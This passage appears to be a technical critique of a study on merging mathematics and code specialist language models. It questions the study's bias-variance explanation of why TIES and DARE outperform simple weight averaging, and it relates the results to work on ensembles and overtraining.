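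To explain the pattern, they estimated bias, variance and covariance at each stage. After $T^*$, bias fell while variance and covariance rose. They hypothesize that TIES and DARE filter out the extra variance and that simple averaging passes it on.

The decomposition doesn't fit this experiment well, because a mathematics specialist and a code specialist don't come from the same distribution of learning procedures. Their expected predictions differ, so part of the measured "variance" is the intended difference between their skills. The merging methods also differ in more than how they treat random variation. Simple averaging keeps only a fifth of a change that only one specialist made, whereas TIES can keep it at nearly full strength.

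The analogy with random forests would also predict that simple averaging benefits from high variance, at least until the covariance or locality term becomes too large. Growth in either term is a plausible cause of simple averaging's decline. The loss barrier between pairs of specialists grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate, but if the loss is the usual cross-entropy per token, an increase of 0.35 multiplies perplexity by 1.4. They didn't run prediction ensembles of the same specialists, which would have shown how much of the decline came from averaging weights.

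They cite closer evidence from ensembles for a single task. Ranjan and colleagues (2024) found that the checkpoints with the best individual validation scores weren't the best to combine. For merging, Horoi and colleagues (2025) found that overtraining hurt TIES and DARE as well as simple averaging, in smaller image and language models. They attributed the damage to the merged model forgetting difficult examples that the specialists had memorized. WARM's experiment with swapped labels suggests that such forgetting helps when the memorized labels are wrong. It can still hurt when the examples are correct but difficult.
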